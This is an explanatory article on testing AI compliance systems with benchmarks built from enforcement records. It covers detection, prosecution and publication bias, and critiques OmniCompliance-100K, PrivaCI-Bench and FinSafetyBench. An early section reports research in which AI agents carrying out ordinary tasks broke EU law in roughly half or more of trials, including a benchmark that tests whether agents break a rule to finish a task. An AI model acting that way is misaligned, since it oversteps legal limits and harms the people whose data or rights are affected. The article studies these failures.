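# Testing AI compliance systems on enforcement records: detection bias, undetected violations and what a score can certify

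## How an enforcement record becomes a test set

Legal compliance means keeping an organisation's conduct within the rules that apply to it. Much of the work consists of comparing a policy, a contract or an account of what happened with the text of a rule. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, handle such text well, and startups are already automating the core compliance tasks, according to Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in production whose verdicts have legal consequences.

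Anyone who buys or regulates an AI compliance system needs to know how often it is wrong. Developers increasingly try to measure this by testing the system on enforcement records, which are published accounts of official action against violations, such as fines, settlements, warnings and judgments. These records include only violations that somebody caught.

### Judging conduct and acting

Compliance AI comes in two kinds, and testing one doesn't test the other. One kind, the compliance assessor, judges conduct. Given a description of a case and a rule, it returns a verdict of compliant or non-compliant. For example, a hospital's privacy officer might paste in an account of how a ward shares patient lists with a transport firm, add the relevant paragraph of health privacy law, and ask whether the law allows the arrangement.

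An acting agent carries out tasks itself, such as sending email, querying databases or filling in forms, and it can break a rule even when the instruction it was given is legal. If the same hospital asks an agent to invite last year's patients to an open day, the agent may take their addresses from medical records that the hospital has no right to use for publicity.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 600 ordinary requests of this sort, spread over six areas of EU law. An agent could fulfil each request lawfully or unlawfully, and the researchers checked the commands it issued against a list of legal requirements. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3% of trials and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1%. Adding the text of the relevant law to Gemini's instructions made a negligible difference, which suggests that knowing a rule and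 following it are separate abilities.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that compliance rates across twelve models spanned 46 percentage points under identical conditions. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) places an agent in a simulated workplace where it can't finish its task without breaking a rule, and measures whether it stops or breaks the rule. These tests of acting agents use constructed situations, while enforcement records are used mainly in tests of assessors.

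### Why developers turn to enforcement cases

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases used to test different systems. Each case has a label, the accepted answer, which here is "violation" or "lawful". Getting labels that a lawyer would trust is harder than inventing cases.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for the EU's AI Act, uses cases that a language model generated and legal experts annotated. Expert annotation gives credible labels, but developers have to find and pay the experts. Other developers have a model write cases to fit categories they drew up themselves. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), who collected some 106,000 cases in *OmniCompliance-100K*, object that such data lacks variety and transfers poorly to real use.

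Enforcement cases seem to avoid both troubles. The events happened, and the documents are public. A decision normally names the rule that the offender broke, so it provides the pairing of case and rule that an assessor needs as input. The label also carries more authority than a hired annotator's opinion, because it comes from a regulator that examined the evidence and had the legal power to decide, and the finding stands unless a court overturns it.

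Researchers also reuse such collections. For their audit of five models, Sadhu and colleagues took the labels from OmniCompliance-100K. Any distortion in how cases entered that collection carries over into their audit.

### From conduct to test case

Following one violation makes the distortion easier to see. A dental clinic's office manager might give a marketing firm a list of 300 patients and their treatments in return for cheaper advertising. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, forbids this without the patients' permission. The path from this violation to a benchmark entry has five steps: conduct, detection, the decision to pursue, publication and collection.

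At the first step, only the manager makes a decision, and no disclosures have dropped out yet. The email is one of thousands of disclosures that clinics make that day. Most are lawful, and nobody has a list of the ones that aren't.

Officials depend largely on other people to detect violations. A patient who receives an advertisement for dentures, for example, may wonder how the sender knew they needed them and complain to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose Office for Civil Rights enforces HIPAA. HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* counts 30,256 new complaints in 2024. The office also opened 730 reviews that did not start from a complaint, but 663 of these followed reports of data breaches that affected at least 500 people. Another 65 followed press coverage, repeated complaints about one organisation or similar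 prompts. Audits might have found violations that no one had reported. The law requires periodic audits, but the office began none in 2024 because it lacked the money.

So if the 300 patients notice nothing, the clinic's email becomes an undetected violation. It appears in the data as ordinary lawful business, or not at all. The same happens if a patient notices but doesn't complain, or complains too late. Complaints are due within 180 days of when the person knew or should have known about the email, unless the office waives the limit.

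Suppose one patient does complain in time. Now the office decides whether to pursue the matter, and it pursues few. This is what became of the 28,228 complaints that it resolved in 2024:

| Outcome | Complaints |
|---|---:|
| Closed before any investigation | 17,466 |
| Technical assistance (advice on how to comply) instead of an investigation | 9,392 |
| Investigated | 1,370 |

Of the investigations, 663 led to corrective action and 704 ended because there was not enough evidence. Nine complaint cases ended in a financial settlement or a penalty. Many of the complaints closed early concerned organisations that HIPAA does not cover, or conduct that it permits. The 28,228 complaints are therefore not a count of violations, and dividing nine by that total would not give a detection rate.

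Still, some real violations drop out at this stage. According to HHS's *Enforcement Data*, one ground on which the office may drop a case is that the organisation has taken steps to comply and the office can use its resources better elsewhere. A small clinic that apologises and stops the violation might well have its case dropped on this ground.

European data protection authorities also rarely impose fines. *Data Protection Day* (2025), by the privacy campaign group noyb, finds from the authorities' own statistics for 2018 to 2023 that on average 1.3% of their cases ended in a fine. The figure was 0.03% in the Netherlands and 6.84% in Slovakia. noyb litigates for more fines and interprets the figures in that light, but it did not produce the counts. Differences in how authorities count and handle cases seem a likelier explanation for the more than 200-fold gap between the two countries than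 better compliance in the Netherlands.

The authority decides separately whether to publish a case, within the limits of national law. In the US, HHS's *Resolution Agreements* page lists civil penalties and settlements, in which an organisation accepts certain duties and reports to the department, generally for three years. The department's annual report describes the 22 such cases of 2024, nine from complaints and thirteen from reviews. Most of the other corrective actions appear in the report only as part of a total, without the details needed to write a test case.

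The European counterpart is the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a public list of fines under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It holds 3,195 cases, and Hu and colleagues point to it as a source of real cases. The law firm CMS, which runs the list, acknowledges that it is incomplete. In some countries publishing a decision can count as a separate sanction, and CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026) describes the actual number of cases as "likely to be significantly higher" than the tracker's.

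Other figures give a rough idea of how much higher. European authorities issued 2,161 fines in 2025, according to GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*. CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026) shows that the tracker grew by 440 fines, about a fifth as many, between its 2025 edition and March 2026. The fraction is approximate because the two periods do not match exactly and some fines surface late.

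Slovakia is a stronger example. Its authority issued 542 fines in 2025, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. But Slovakia is not among the four countries with the most fines in the tracker (Spain, Italy, Romania and Poland), and the lowest of those four totals, covering all years since 2018, is 106. Most of the Slovak fines must therefore be missing from its count. They averaged less than €900, and CMS suspects that some countries publish only their larger fines. Spain, which publishes even small ones, accounts for 1,048 of the 2,685 fines with complete details.

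In the last step, the benchmark's developer chooses cases from public sources, summarises each one, attaches a rule and records a label. Hu and colleagues say this is difficult because the sources are scattered across many websites, they come in different file formats, and identifying the cases that really fit a rule takes expertise. Notices too short to explain what happened are of little use, and cases under rules that the developer left out are not included. If the dental clinic's case gets through this step, the recorded violation becomes a test item consisting of a paragraph about a practice that shared patient data with a marketing firm, a clause of HIPAA, and the label "violation".

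### Counting right and wrong answers

With labelled cases in hand, scoring an assessor is a matter of counting. Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 cases:

| | Assessor flags the case | Assessor passes the case | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Lawful | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are violations, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of violations that the system flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 of 125, or 64%. The false-positive rate is the share of lawful cases that the system wrongly flags, 45 of 900, or 5%.

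Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 93.5%, but an assessor that passed every case without reading it would score 90%.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If the same assessor reviewed 10,000 real cases, of which 1% were violations, and its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, it would flag 80 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 lawful cases. Its precision would fall from 64% to about 14%, meaning that about six in seven flags would be false alarms.

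These rates may one day have legal consequences. A model clause that Lawfare published would let a regulation take effect only once an automated system keeps both false positives and false negatives to 1%. An official checking that condition would need to know which cases the rates cover.

### Caught violations and all violations

One line of arithmetic connects the violations that authorities catch with the violations that occur:

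Pr(violation and caught) = Pr(violation) × Pr(caught | violation)

Pr stands for probability, or a share of cases, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the share of all cases that are violations an authority found. The first term on the right is prevalence. The second is the detection likelihood, the share of violations that an authority found.

Suppose that a country has 10,000 clinics, that in one year its regulator catches 40 of them selling patient lists, and that it pursues and publishes every case. The published cases then cover 0.4% of clinics. The regulator would publish the same 40 decisions if 50 clinics sold lists and it caught 80% of them, if 400 did and it caught 10%, or if 4,000 did and it caught 1%. Someone who has only the decisions knows the violation rate multiplied by the detection rate, but can't work out either rate separately.

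Real records are even less complete, because authorities do not pursue or publish everything they find. The cases lost this way can in principle be counted, since the regulator has a file on each complaint it closed and each fine it did not publish. But it has no file on violations that nobody noticed, so closer reading of the existing files will not recover them.

Recall on a benchmark of enforcement cases is therefore recall on detected violations, the left side of the equation. An assessor may flag 80 of 100 recorded violations, including the dental clinic's, which was detected because a patient received an advertisement and complained. Another clinic sold its patient list to a buyer who never contacted the patients, so they never found out. The benchmark contains no such case, so the assessor's score doesn't establish whether it would flag the second clinic too.

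## What an enforcement-based benchmark contains

Hu and colleagues released OmniCompliance-100K in March 2026 and describe it as the first large collection of real-world compliance cases. It holds 106,009 cases attached to 12,985 rules. The collection is much looser than an archive of violations that regulators confirmed, mainly because of how the researchers searched for cases. A buyer could easily mistake it for such an archive, because the researchers point to enforcement actions, investigations and court rulings as a rich source that earlier benchmarks had neglected.

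### Collecting the cases

A team that included three doctoral students in computational linguistics first created the rules, spending a month turning 74 laws, company policies and guidelines into outlines. A "rule" is one path through an outline, from the title down to a single provision. The documents include the GDPR, HIPAA, Reddit's terms of use, EU law on medical devices and a catalogue of cybersecurity measures. Because the team split up whole documents, some of the rules are introductory remarks that impose no duty.

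Grok-4.1, a language model that xAI released in November 2025, then searched the web for cases under each rule. The prompt specified 8 to 10 real-world examples, which could include fines, investigations, "compliance successes", corporate scandals and best practices. If Grok found no exact match, it was to offer "closely analogous" examples instead. For each example, it described the background and the outcome separately and labelled the conduct as either violating the rule or complying with it. It also had to provide a link or, failing that, a search term.

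Grok came close to filling this quota almost everywhere:

| Source of the rules | Rules | Cases | Cases per rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HIPAA | 1,436 | 12,913 | 9.0 |
| GDPR | 667 | 6,065 | 9.1 |
| EU AI Act | 1,245 | 11,205 | 9.0 |
| California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI | 166 | 1,501 | 9.0 |
| Reddit's policies | 977 | 8,832 | 9.0 |

The number of cases depends on the number of rules and hardly at all on how often anyone enforces them. The one clear exception is the cybersecurity catalogue, which has fewer cases than rules. HHS published 22 settlements and penalties in 2024, and at that rate it would need almost 600 years to supply the 12,913 HIPAA cases. Most of these cases must therefore be something other than published penalties, or the same penalties must appear many times under different rules.

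There are signs of such repetition in the GDPR cases. Hu and colleagues recorded which articles each case refers to, which may not include the article Grok was searching for. Cases found for almost any part of the GDPR refer to the same few articles, on general principles, security, breach notices and transfers abroad. The researchers conclude that these articles are essential for checking compliance. The pattern could be explained equally well by authorities mostly citing these articles, since a search for a rarely enforced article would then turn up cases about the commonly cited ones.

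### Who decided the labels

Grok's verdicts became the labels, with 65,624 cases marked "prohibited" and 40,385 marked "permitted". Grok only had to report the ruling if a regulator had ruled on the conduct, but it made the legal judgment itself in all other cases.

The search prompt contains two example answers that rest on very different evidence. One lists the Australian bank Westpac as violating anti-money-laundering rules and links to the regulator's announcement of a A$1.3 billion penalty. The other lists Tesla as complying with environmental standards and links to Tesla's own sustainability page. The Tesla answer is based partly on the claim that the company "avoided penalties", which is weak evidence if nobody inspected the factories.

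The researchers had people check how relevant the rules were to the cases, but not whether the verdicts were correct. Three doctoral students in computational linguistics read 2,220 cases, 30 for each law or policy, and rated the rule's relevance from 1 (no connection) to 3 (directly applicable). Their average rating, converted to a percentage, was 91.77%. Three language models did the same task, with averages from 91.32% to 95.90%.

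These ratings show that Grok usually stayed on topic, but not that its verdicts were right or that the events happened as it described them, since a case with the wrong label could have earned full marks.

### Six cases up close

Hu and colleagues print six of their cases, presumably chosen as good illustrations. The six therefore can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they show what qualifies as a real case in the collection.

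| Case | Rule | Outcome, as Grok reports it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Kentucky drops a pregnant student from a training programme | US ban on sex discrimination in education | A civil rights office finds violations; the student receives $237,500 | Violates |
| Tencent's reading app collects location data and contacts | Chinese ban on gathering data unrelated to the service | Removal from app stores and a fine of 200,000 yuan | Violates |
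| ING, a Dutch bank, is slow to answer requests about suspicious transactions | EU text on how quickly financial intelligence units should answer each other | A €775 million settlement in 2018 | Violates |
| WhatsApp sends European users' data to the US | GDPR right to hear about safeguards for data sent abroad | A proposed fine and "ongoing compliance requirements" | Violates |
| Mistral releases its Mixtral model with few details on safety testing | Statement in SB 53 that AI developers report too little | No action by any authority | Violates |
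| ROBORDER, an EU research project, develops border surveillance | AI Act ban on real-time biometric identification by police in public places | "No violations recorded" | Complies |

In the Kentucky case, an authority investigated the conduct and found a breach of the rule in question, as a reader would expect of an enforcement-based benchmark. The Tencent case fits that expectation nearly as well, although the penalty seems to be based on Chinese regulations other than the one the paper lists it under.

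ING paid a penalty, but the rule attached to it doesn't apply to the bank. The rule comes from the explanatory part of a 2024 EU directive, issued six years after the settlement. It concerns financial intelligence units, the state agencies that collect reports of suspicious transactions, so a bank can't break it. An assessor that correctly answered "permitted" for this reason would be marked wrong.

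No authority's decision supports the label on the Mixtral case. Mistral, a French AI company, released the model in late 2023. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The release therefore could not have violated the law.

The chosen provision would be a problem even if the dates fitted. The full text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with a list of what the legislature "finds and declares". The rule in the Mixtral case is item (l) on that list, and it explains why the state wants mandatory reporting but requires nothing. The law's duties come later and cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that doesn't appear in the case. A developer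 can also meet the reporting duty with a model card, the kind of document that Mistral published. Grok seems to have matched a complaint about thin documentation to a law on the same subject and labelled the result a violation.

ROBORDER has the opposite label and a similar problem with dates. The case describes a project that explored facial and gait recognition at the EU's external borders from 2017 to 2020. It is labelled as complying with a ban in the AI Act, which came into force only in August 2024. According to the case's outcome, nobody deployed the system in public places for law enforcement. If so, the ban would not have applied, and "not applicable" would be a better label than "complies", but OmniCompliance-100K has no "not applicable" label.

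Some of the facts also look doubtful. The project ran until 31 August 2021, according to AlgorithmWatch's *ROBORDER*. Grok wrote that the developers tested prototypes in controlled environments and that the final report stressed compliance with emerging AI rules. *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, a summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, describes successful demonstrations in the field. It covers data protection and informed consent but doesn't mention AI rules, faces or gait. The publications that CORDIS lists under the project's full name, *autonomous swarm of heterogeneous RObots for BORDER surveillance*, are largely about radar, oil spills, object detection and drone control. None of this rules out work on facial recognition, since these are only public summaries. But anyone who had tried to verify the case would have found a problem with at least the end date.

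All six cases involve real organisations, and Grok did not make up any of the scenarios from nothing. However, only some cases record a real decision about the rule the assessor has to apply.

### How many cases come from enforcement?

Hu and colleagues do not report how many cases come from each type of source. Enforcement could supply at most 62% of the collection, if all 65,624 cases labeled "prohibited" were recorded violations. The true share must be lower, because the Mixtral case has that label without being a recorded violation, and it is unlikely to be the only one.

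The breakdown by law gives some idea of how much lower. Company policies account for 33,214 cases, or 31% of the total. No public authority investigates and rules on alleged breaches of these policies, though X or GitHub may well enforce its terms by removing a post or closing an account.

Another 12,706 cases fall under the AI Act and SB 53, both very new laws. SB 53 had been in effect for less than three months when the dataset came out. Companies report serious incidents to a state office, but the law exempts those reports from public records requests, and the office's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. Few if any of the 1,501 SB 53 cases can therefore be records of the law's enforcement.

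*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported in February 2025 that no AI Act cases existed, so it used 3,000 written by a language model. Four of the researchers also worked on OmniCompliance-100K, which appeared thirteen months later with 11,205 AI Act cases, all described as real. Authorities can hardly have produced that many in the meantime. The instruction to accept close analogues more likely explains the number, and ROBORDER appears to be a case included because of it.

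### What the scores measure

Hu and colleagues gave the background descriptions to 17 models from 2024 and 2025 and asked whether each case was permitted or prohibited. They report the macro-F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for violations and the F1 for lawful cases, so both groups count equally, whatever their size. In the invented benchmark of 1,000 cases above, precision was 64% and recall 80%, which gives an F1 of 71% for violations. The same calculation for the lawful cases gives 96%, so the macro-F1 is about 84%.

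These are some of the averages:

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.62 |
| Grok-4.1 | 85.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.94 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 76.02 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 67.86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.06 |
| WildGuard-7B | 38.41 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 28.16 |

The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. A 3-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop, outperformed both Grok-4.1 and a larger model from its own family. The researchers conclude that companies could use models of this size to monitor compliance cheaply.

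That conclusion depends on the labels being right, and Grok's own result is a reason to doubt them. Grok wrote the descriptions and chose the labels, but when it was tested on the same descriptions, its answers often differed from those labels. It had less information during the test, which leaves out the outcome of the case. The neutral descriptions may omit facts that the verdicts depended on, or many of the verdicts may have been arbitrary to begin with. Without a check of the labels, nobody can tell which, and a three-point lead over Grok is not evidence of better legal judgment.

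Small models may also have picked up on tone. Grok was supposed to avoid words that revealed the verdict, but in the printed cases Tencent's app has "unnecessary access" to contacts and Mistral's disclosures are "less comprehensive" than its rivals'. A reader could guess both labels from this wording without ever having seen the rules.

The two lowest scores belong to Llama Guard and WildGuard, guardrail models that companies use to screen chatbot conversations for harmful content. Hu and colleagues take the poor results as a sign that current safety training is too narrow, but the two models may simply have given nearly the same answer to every case. A program that always answered "permitted" would score about 27.6 on these labels, and one that always answered "prohibited" would score about 38.2. Llama Guard and WildGuard scored within a point of those two figures. Such uniform answers might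 be expected from a tool that looks for abuse when it is given calm accounts of corporate record-keeping.

The results by topic also depend on whether the labels are right. The leading models scored 95% to 97% on EU financial rules. None of the four models that the researchers compared chapter by chapter on the AI Act reached 80% on the chapter that lists banned practices. The researchers see a dangerous gap in the models' understanding, but the ROBORDER case comes from the same chapter, and a model that knows the law well will lose points wherever the label is wrong.

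### Two smaller benchmarks

PrivaCI-Bench, the source of the synthetic AI Act cases, also contains a large set of genuine enforcement decisions. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *FinSafetyBench*, started from court judgments on financial crime. Both differ from OmniCompliance-100K in where the labels come from and in who checked them:

| | OmniCompliance-100K | PrivaCI-Bench | FinSafetyBench |
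|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 106,009 cases | 6,417 cases | 1,881 requests |
| Sources | Web search by Grok-4.1 | Fines, court cases, privacy policies, model-written cases | Chinese judgments, mock exam questions, older test sets |
| Labels | Prohibited or permitted | Prohibited, permitted or not applicable | The model should always refuse |
| Human check | Relevance of the rule, in 2,220 cases | Labels and other details, in 30 cases per law | Every request |
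| Checkers | Three doctoral students in computational linguistics | Three of the authors | Three finance students |

About 2,700 of the cases in PrivaCI-Bench record real disputes or penalties. Hu and colleagues round this up to around 3,000 "court cases", but 2,462 of them come from GDPR enforcement trackers and similar databases, where the decision is often a regulator's fine. The rest are 211 HIPAA cases from an earlier dataset and 69 cases from the American Civil Liberties Union.

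For the GDPR cases, the "prohibited" label has a firm basis because an authority had reached a decision. But all 2,462 cases are prohibited, so Li and colleagues took permitted examples mainly from technology companies' privacy policies, reasoning that lawyers draft them carefully to satisfy the law. Most of the lawful examples in this part of the benchmark are therefore companies' promises rather than records of their conduct, and a model could do well by telling a privacy policy from a report of misconduct.

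A model could also score well without using the text, since answering "prohibited" every time would be right for 78.5% of the GDPR cases. QwQ-32B, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, scored 80.45% with a direct question, and Mistral-7B scored only 72.29%. The best result was GPT-4o-mini's 92.03%.

Li and colleagues checked labels, which the OmniCompliance team did not. Three of them inspected 30 cases for each of the three main laws and agreed with 96.67% of the GDPR labels, equivalent to 29 out of 30. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 17%, and the checkers were judging their own work.

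FinSafetyBench instead tests whether a model refuses to help someone commit a financial crime or breach professional ethics. The researchers took Chinese judgments on crimes such as bribery, insider trading and false invoicing. One language model extracted the offender's method from each judgment, and another rewrote it as a user's request for instructions. The researchers added scenarios from mock exams for the CFA, a qualification for investment analysts. These two sources supplied 1,201 requests, and the other 680 came from three existing test sets. The exam scenarios are fictional, so even here "real-world" describes only part of the material.

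The human check was the most thorough of the three. Three people who had passed the second level of the CFA exam read every finished request, and an item stayed in the benchmark only if they all agreed on its content and category.

Before the students saw a request, the researchers checked that it was harmful by putting it to a model called Qwen2.5-32B and keeping it only if the model consistently refused. This filter was less helpful because it removed any crime subtle enough to get past the model. The remaining requests are easy to recognise as harmful. When Hou and colleagues asked them without any trickery, Llama-3 and InternLM3 also gave full help with fewer than 1% of the financial crimes. Because the benchmark has no lawful requests, a model that refused every question about finance would get a perfect score.

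### The case for real cases

Why go to this trouble when a language model can write test cases in an afternoon? For the safety part of *FinTrust* (2025), another finance benchmark, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 requests from scratch, covering ten kinds of illegal activity such as tax evasion and credit card fraud. Hou and colleagues object that model-written data tends to repeat itself and can't be better than the generator's knowledge of the field. A model that doesn't know how false invoicing works won't write a convincing request for help with it, whereas a judgment sets out who issued the invoices and how the money moved. (Two of the three test sets they borrowed from are ones they criticise on these grounds.)

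Li and colleagues had both kinds of data in one benchmark, so they could compare them. They based their synthetic AI Act cases on the AI Act Compliance Checker, an online questionnaire. They worked through the possible combinations of answers and had GPT-4o turn each into a story. One story printed in the paper describes "EmotionSense", a system that recognises emotions, has an open-source licence and has "undergone substantial modifications". The story repeats the questionnaire answers in full sentences and never describes anyone using the system on a particular person. When the researchers asked five models who was sending what information to whom, the models averaged 74% on the AI Act cases and 81% to 82% on the GDPR and HIPAA cases. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to abstract legal terms and incoherent storytelling. The EmotionSense story illustrates both problems, but the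 laws differ as well as the origin of the cases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using synthetic cases.

The same researchers acknowledge one advantage of synthetic cases, which is that they are unlikely to appear in the models' training data. A well-known fine may appear there along with the verdict, in which case a model could answer correctly from memory.

Hu and colleagues object that synthetic data transfers poorly to real use, but they didn't test this, since they never trained one model on real cases and another on synthetic ones. The objection is plausible for the facts of a case, because real organisations get into situations that no questionnaire would generate. Real cases have a narrower advantage in labels, limited to those where an authority ruled on the conduct under the rule being tested, as in the Kentucky case, rather than those where Grok supplied the ruling.

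Li and colleagues also criticize synthetic data for not reflecting how common each kind of case is in practice. Enforcement records don't reflect this either. The judgments behind FinSafetyBench, for example, describe only the methods of embezzlers and insider traders whom investigators caught.

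## Which violations get detected, pursued and published

Published enforcement records include only violations that were detected, pursued and published, and each of these steps can let some kinds of violations through more easily than others.

Detection bias means that people discover some kinds of violation more often than others. Prosecution bias means that authorities act on some kinds of known violation more often than others. Prosecution here includes fines and settlements as well as criminal trials. Publication bias means that authorities publish only some of the cases they have acted on, or release too little detail for anyone to write a test case.

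The chance that a violation enters the record is the product of three chances:

Pr(recorded | violation) = Pr(caught | violation) × Pr(pursued | caught) × Pr(published | pursued)

The first term on the right is the detection likelihood. Each later term applies only to violations that got through the previous filter, so modest differences multiply. Suppose that clinics commit 1,000 violations of each of two kinds. Some use patient lists for advertising, which patients notice. Others sell the lists to a buyer who never contacts the patients. At every stage, the first kind has one and a half times the chance of the second:

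| | Advertising to patients | Quiet sale of lists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 300 (30%) | 200 (20%) |
| Pursued | 180 (60% of those caught) | 80 (40%) |
| Published | 162 (90% of those pursued) | 48 (60%) |

The two kinds of violation are equally common, but a developer who sampled the record at random would get about 77% advertising cases and 23% quiet sales.

Anyone who wants to correct the record needs to know which filter caused the imbalance. If the regulator published every case it pursued, the totals would be 180 and 80, still more than two to one. If it also disclosed the cases it dropped, the totals would be 300 and 200, and no disclosure could remove the remaining imbalance.

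### Who finds violations

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first exposed each known fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 lawsuits in which shareholders accused a company of misleading them. They kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, since small settlements often mean a weak claim. Further checks left 216 cases. For each one, they searched about 800 news articles to find the person or organisation that had first exposed the fraud.

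In 64 cases the company itself brought the problem to light, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders and employees exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---:|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
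| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The agency with the main legal responsibility for policing securities fraud exposed about one case in fourteen. Detecting the rest depended on whether someone else could see the fraud and had a reason to reveal it.

One such reason is money. US law gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and much of the health care industry's revenue comes from the government. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Those who won a reward under this law collected $46.7 million on average. Without a reward, employees risk more than they stand to gain by reporting. Of all the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs,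 quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

These percentages cover only frauds that came to light. They don't show that health care frauds come to light more often, because employees there may just have reported the fraud before a journalist or auditor would have. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their data omit frauds that nobody caught and those that companies stopped before the public heard of them. A later estimate is that only about a third of corporate fraud comes to light.

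Complaints are also more likely to expose violations that customers can see. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026), in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, read 205 European decisions from the GDPR's first five years on people's right to have their data erased. In 54 cases the company never answered the request, and in 25 it answered late. Altogether, 49% of the decisions cite failures in dealing with the person who made the request, and 37% cite mistakes about whether the law required erasure. The researchers point out that such failures are easier to catch than failures inside a company's storage systems. A customer knows when nobody has replied, but usually can't tell whether a copy of the data remains in a backup.

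They also found no case in which an authority penalised a company for erasing data it should have kept. They suggest companies might lean towards granting requests. But the record would contain few such cases even if wrongful erasure were common, because someone who asked for erasure and got it has no reason to complain. An assessor tested on these decisions would hardly ever face that mistake.

Sun and colleagues then looked at the 40 erasure decisions from the GDPR's sixth year. All fitted categories from the first five years, and 32 closely matched an earlier case. They conclude that companies that had learned from the old decisions could have fully avoided 80% of the new violations. This is good evidence that new enforcement cases resemble old ones, but little evidence about violations in general, because the sixth year's cases also had to be detected, pursued and published. A company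 that never cleared its backups could have gone unnoticed in both periods.

### Inspectors and neighbourhoods

Regular inspections reduce the dependence on complaints, but inspectors differ in what they find. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied unannounced hygiene inspections of Florida restaurants from July 2003 to March 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors making their second visit. Cleaner kitchens are unlikely to explain the difference, because restaurants have to decide how thoroughly to clean before they know which inspector is coming.

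Jin and Lee attribute the gap partly to differences between individual inspectors and partly to newcomers looking with fresh eyes. Each further visit by the same inspector brought an additional drop of only 0.7% to 1.9%. Inspectors also emphasise different parts of the rules, so the choice of inspector can affect which kinds of violation enter the record, as well as how many.

These were mostly minor matters. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, and the average fine was $861. A study of the US Clean Air Act suggests that officials miss serious violations too. Konisky and Reenock (2013), in *Compliance Bias and Environmental (In)Justice*, examined about 40,000 facilities a year from 2001 to 2004. They looked only at "high priority" violators, facilities that fail to meet core obligations such as pollution limits.

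In the official data, every other facility counts as free of such violations, including any whose violations nobody noticed. The researchers therefore used detection-controlled estimation, a statistical method that jointly models whether a firm violates the law and whether officials record the violation. They estimate that facilities in poorer communities and in those with more Hispanic residents were more likely to be serious violators, and that regulators were less likely to list them as such. They found neither pattern for African American communities.

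Their explanation is that officials have less to fear from overlooking a violation where residents lack the means to find it and protest. This fits the finding that the estimated effect was weaker in Hispanic communities with active environmental justice groups. A 10% increase in the Hispanic share of the population went with roughly 150 more undetected serious violators nationwide where no groups were active, and about 50 more where they were very active. It also fits the finding that the effect was stronger in states where senior managers, who are judged partly on their agency's compliance rates, had to approve enforcement decisions.

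Nobody has observed these missing violators, so the estimates depend on the model's assumptions. One assumption is that the rank of the person who signs enforcement decisions affects how often officials record violations but not how often firms commit them. This seems reasonable, since most firms probably don't know who signs. When the researchers treated the official list as complete, the links with ethnicity and class were weaker. A test set drawn from that list would probably contain too few violations from the communities that had the most trouble getting officials to act.

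### Which known cases authorities pursue

US securities law offers an unusual way to study the second filter, because shareholders can sue a company whether or not the SEC does. The consultancy NERA counted an average of about 217 securities class actions a year from 2001 to 2014, excluding a wave of suits over share offerings, most of them filed in 2001. NYU and Cornerstone Research counted between 25 and 38 SEC actions a year against the same kind of defendant, public companies, in fiscal years 2010 to 2015. In the years both counts cover, there were about seven class actions for every SEC action.

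Not every class action exposes a violation. Law firms file them quickly after a share price falls, and many of the suits fail. When Dyck and colleagues screened the suits against large companies, they discarded more than half. But even if half of all class actions had no substance, the remainder would outnumber the SEC's actions by more than three to one. *The road not taken* argues that suits which end in a settlement are at least as likely to involve material misreporting as the accounting cases in which the SEC imposed sanctions. If so, the SEC took no action on many real violations. It may have had good reasons, since a private suit can punish a company without using public money.

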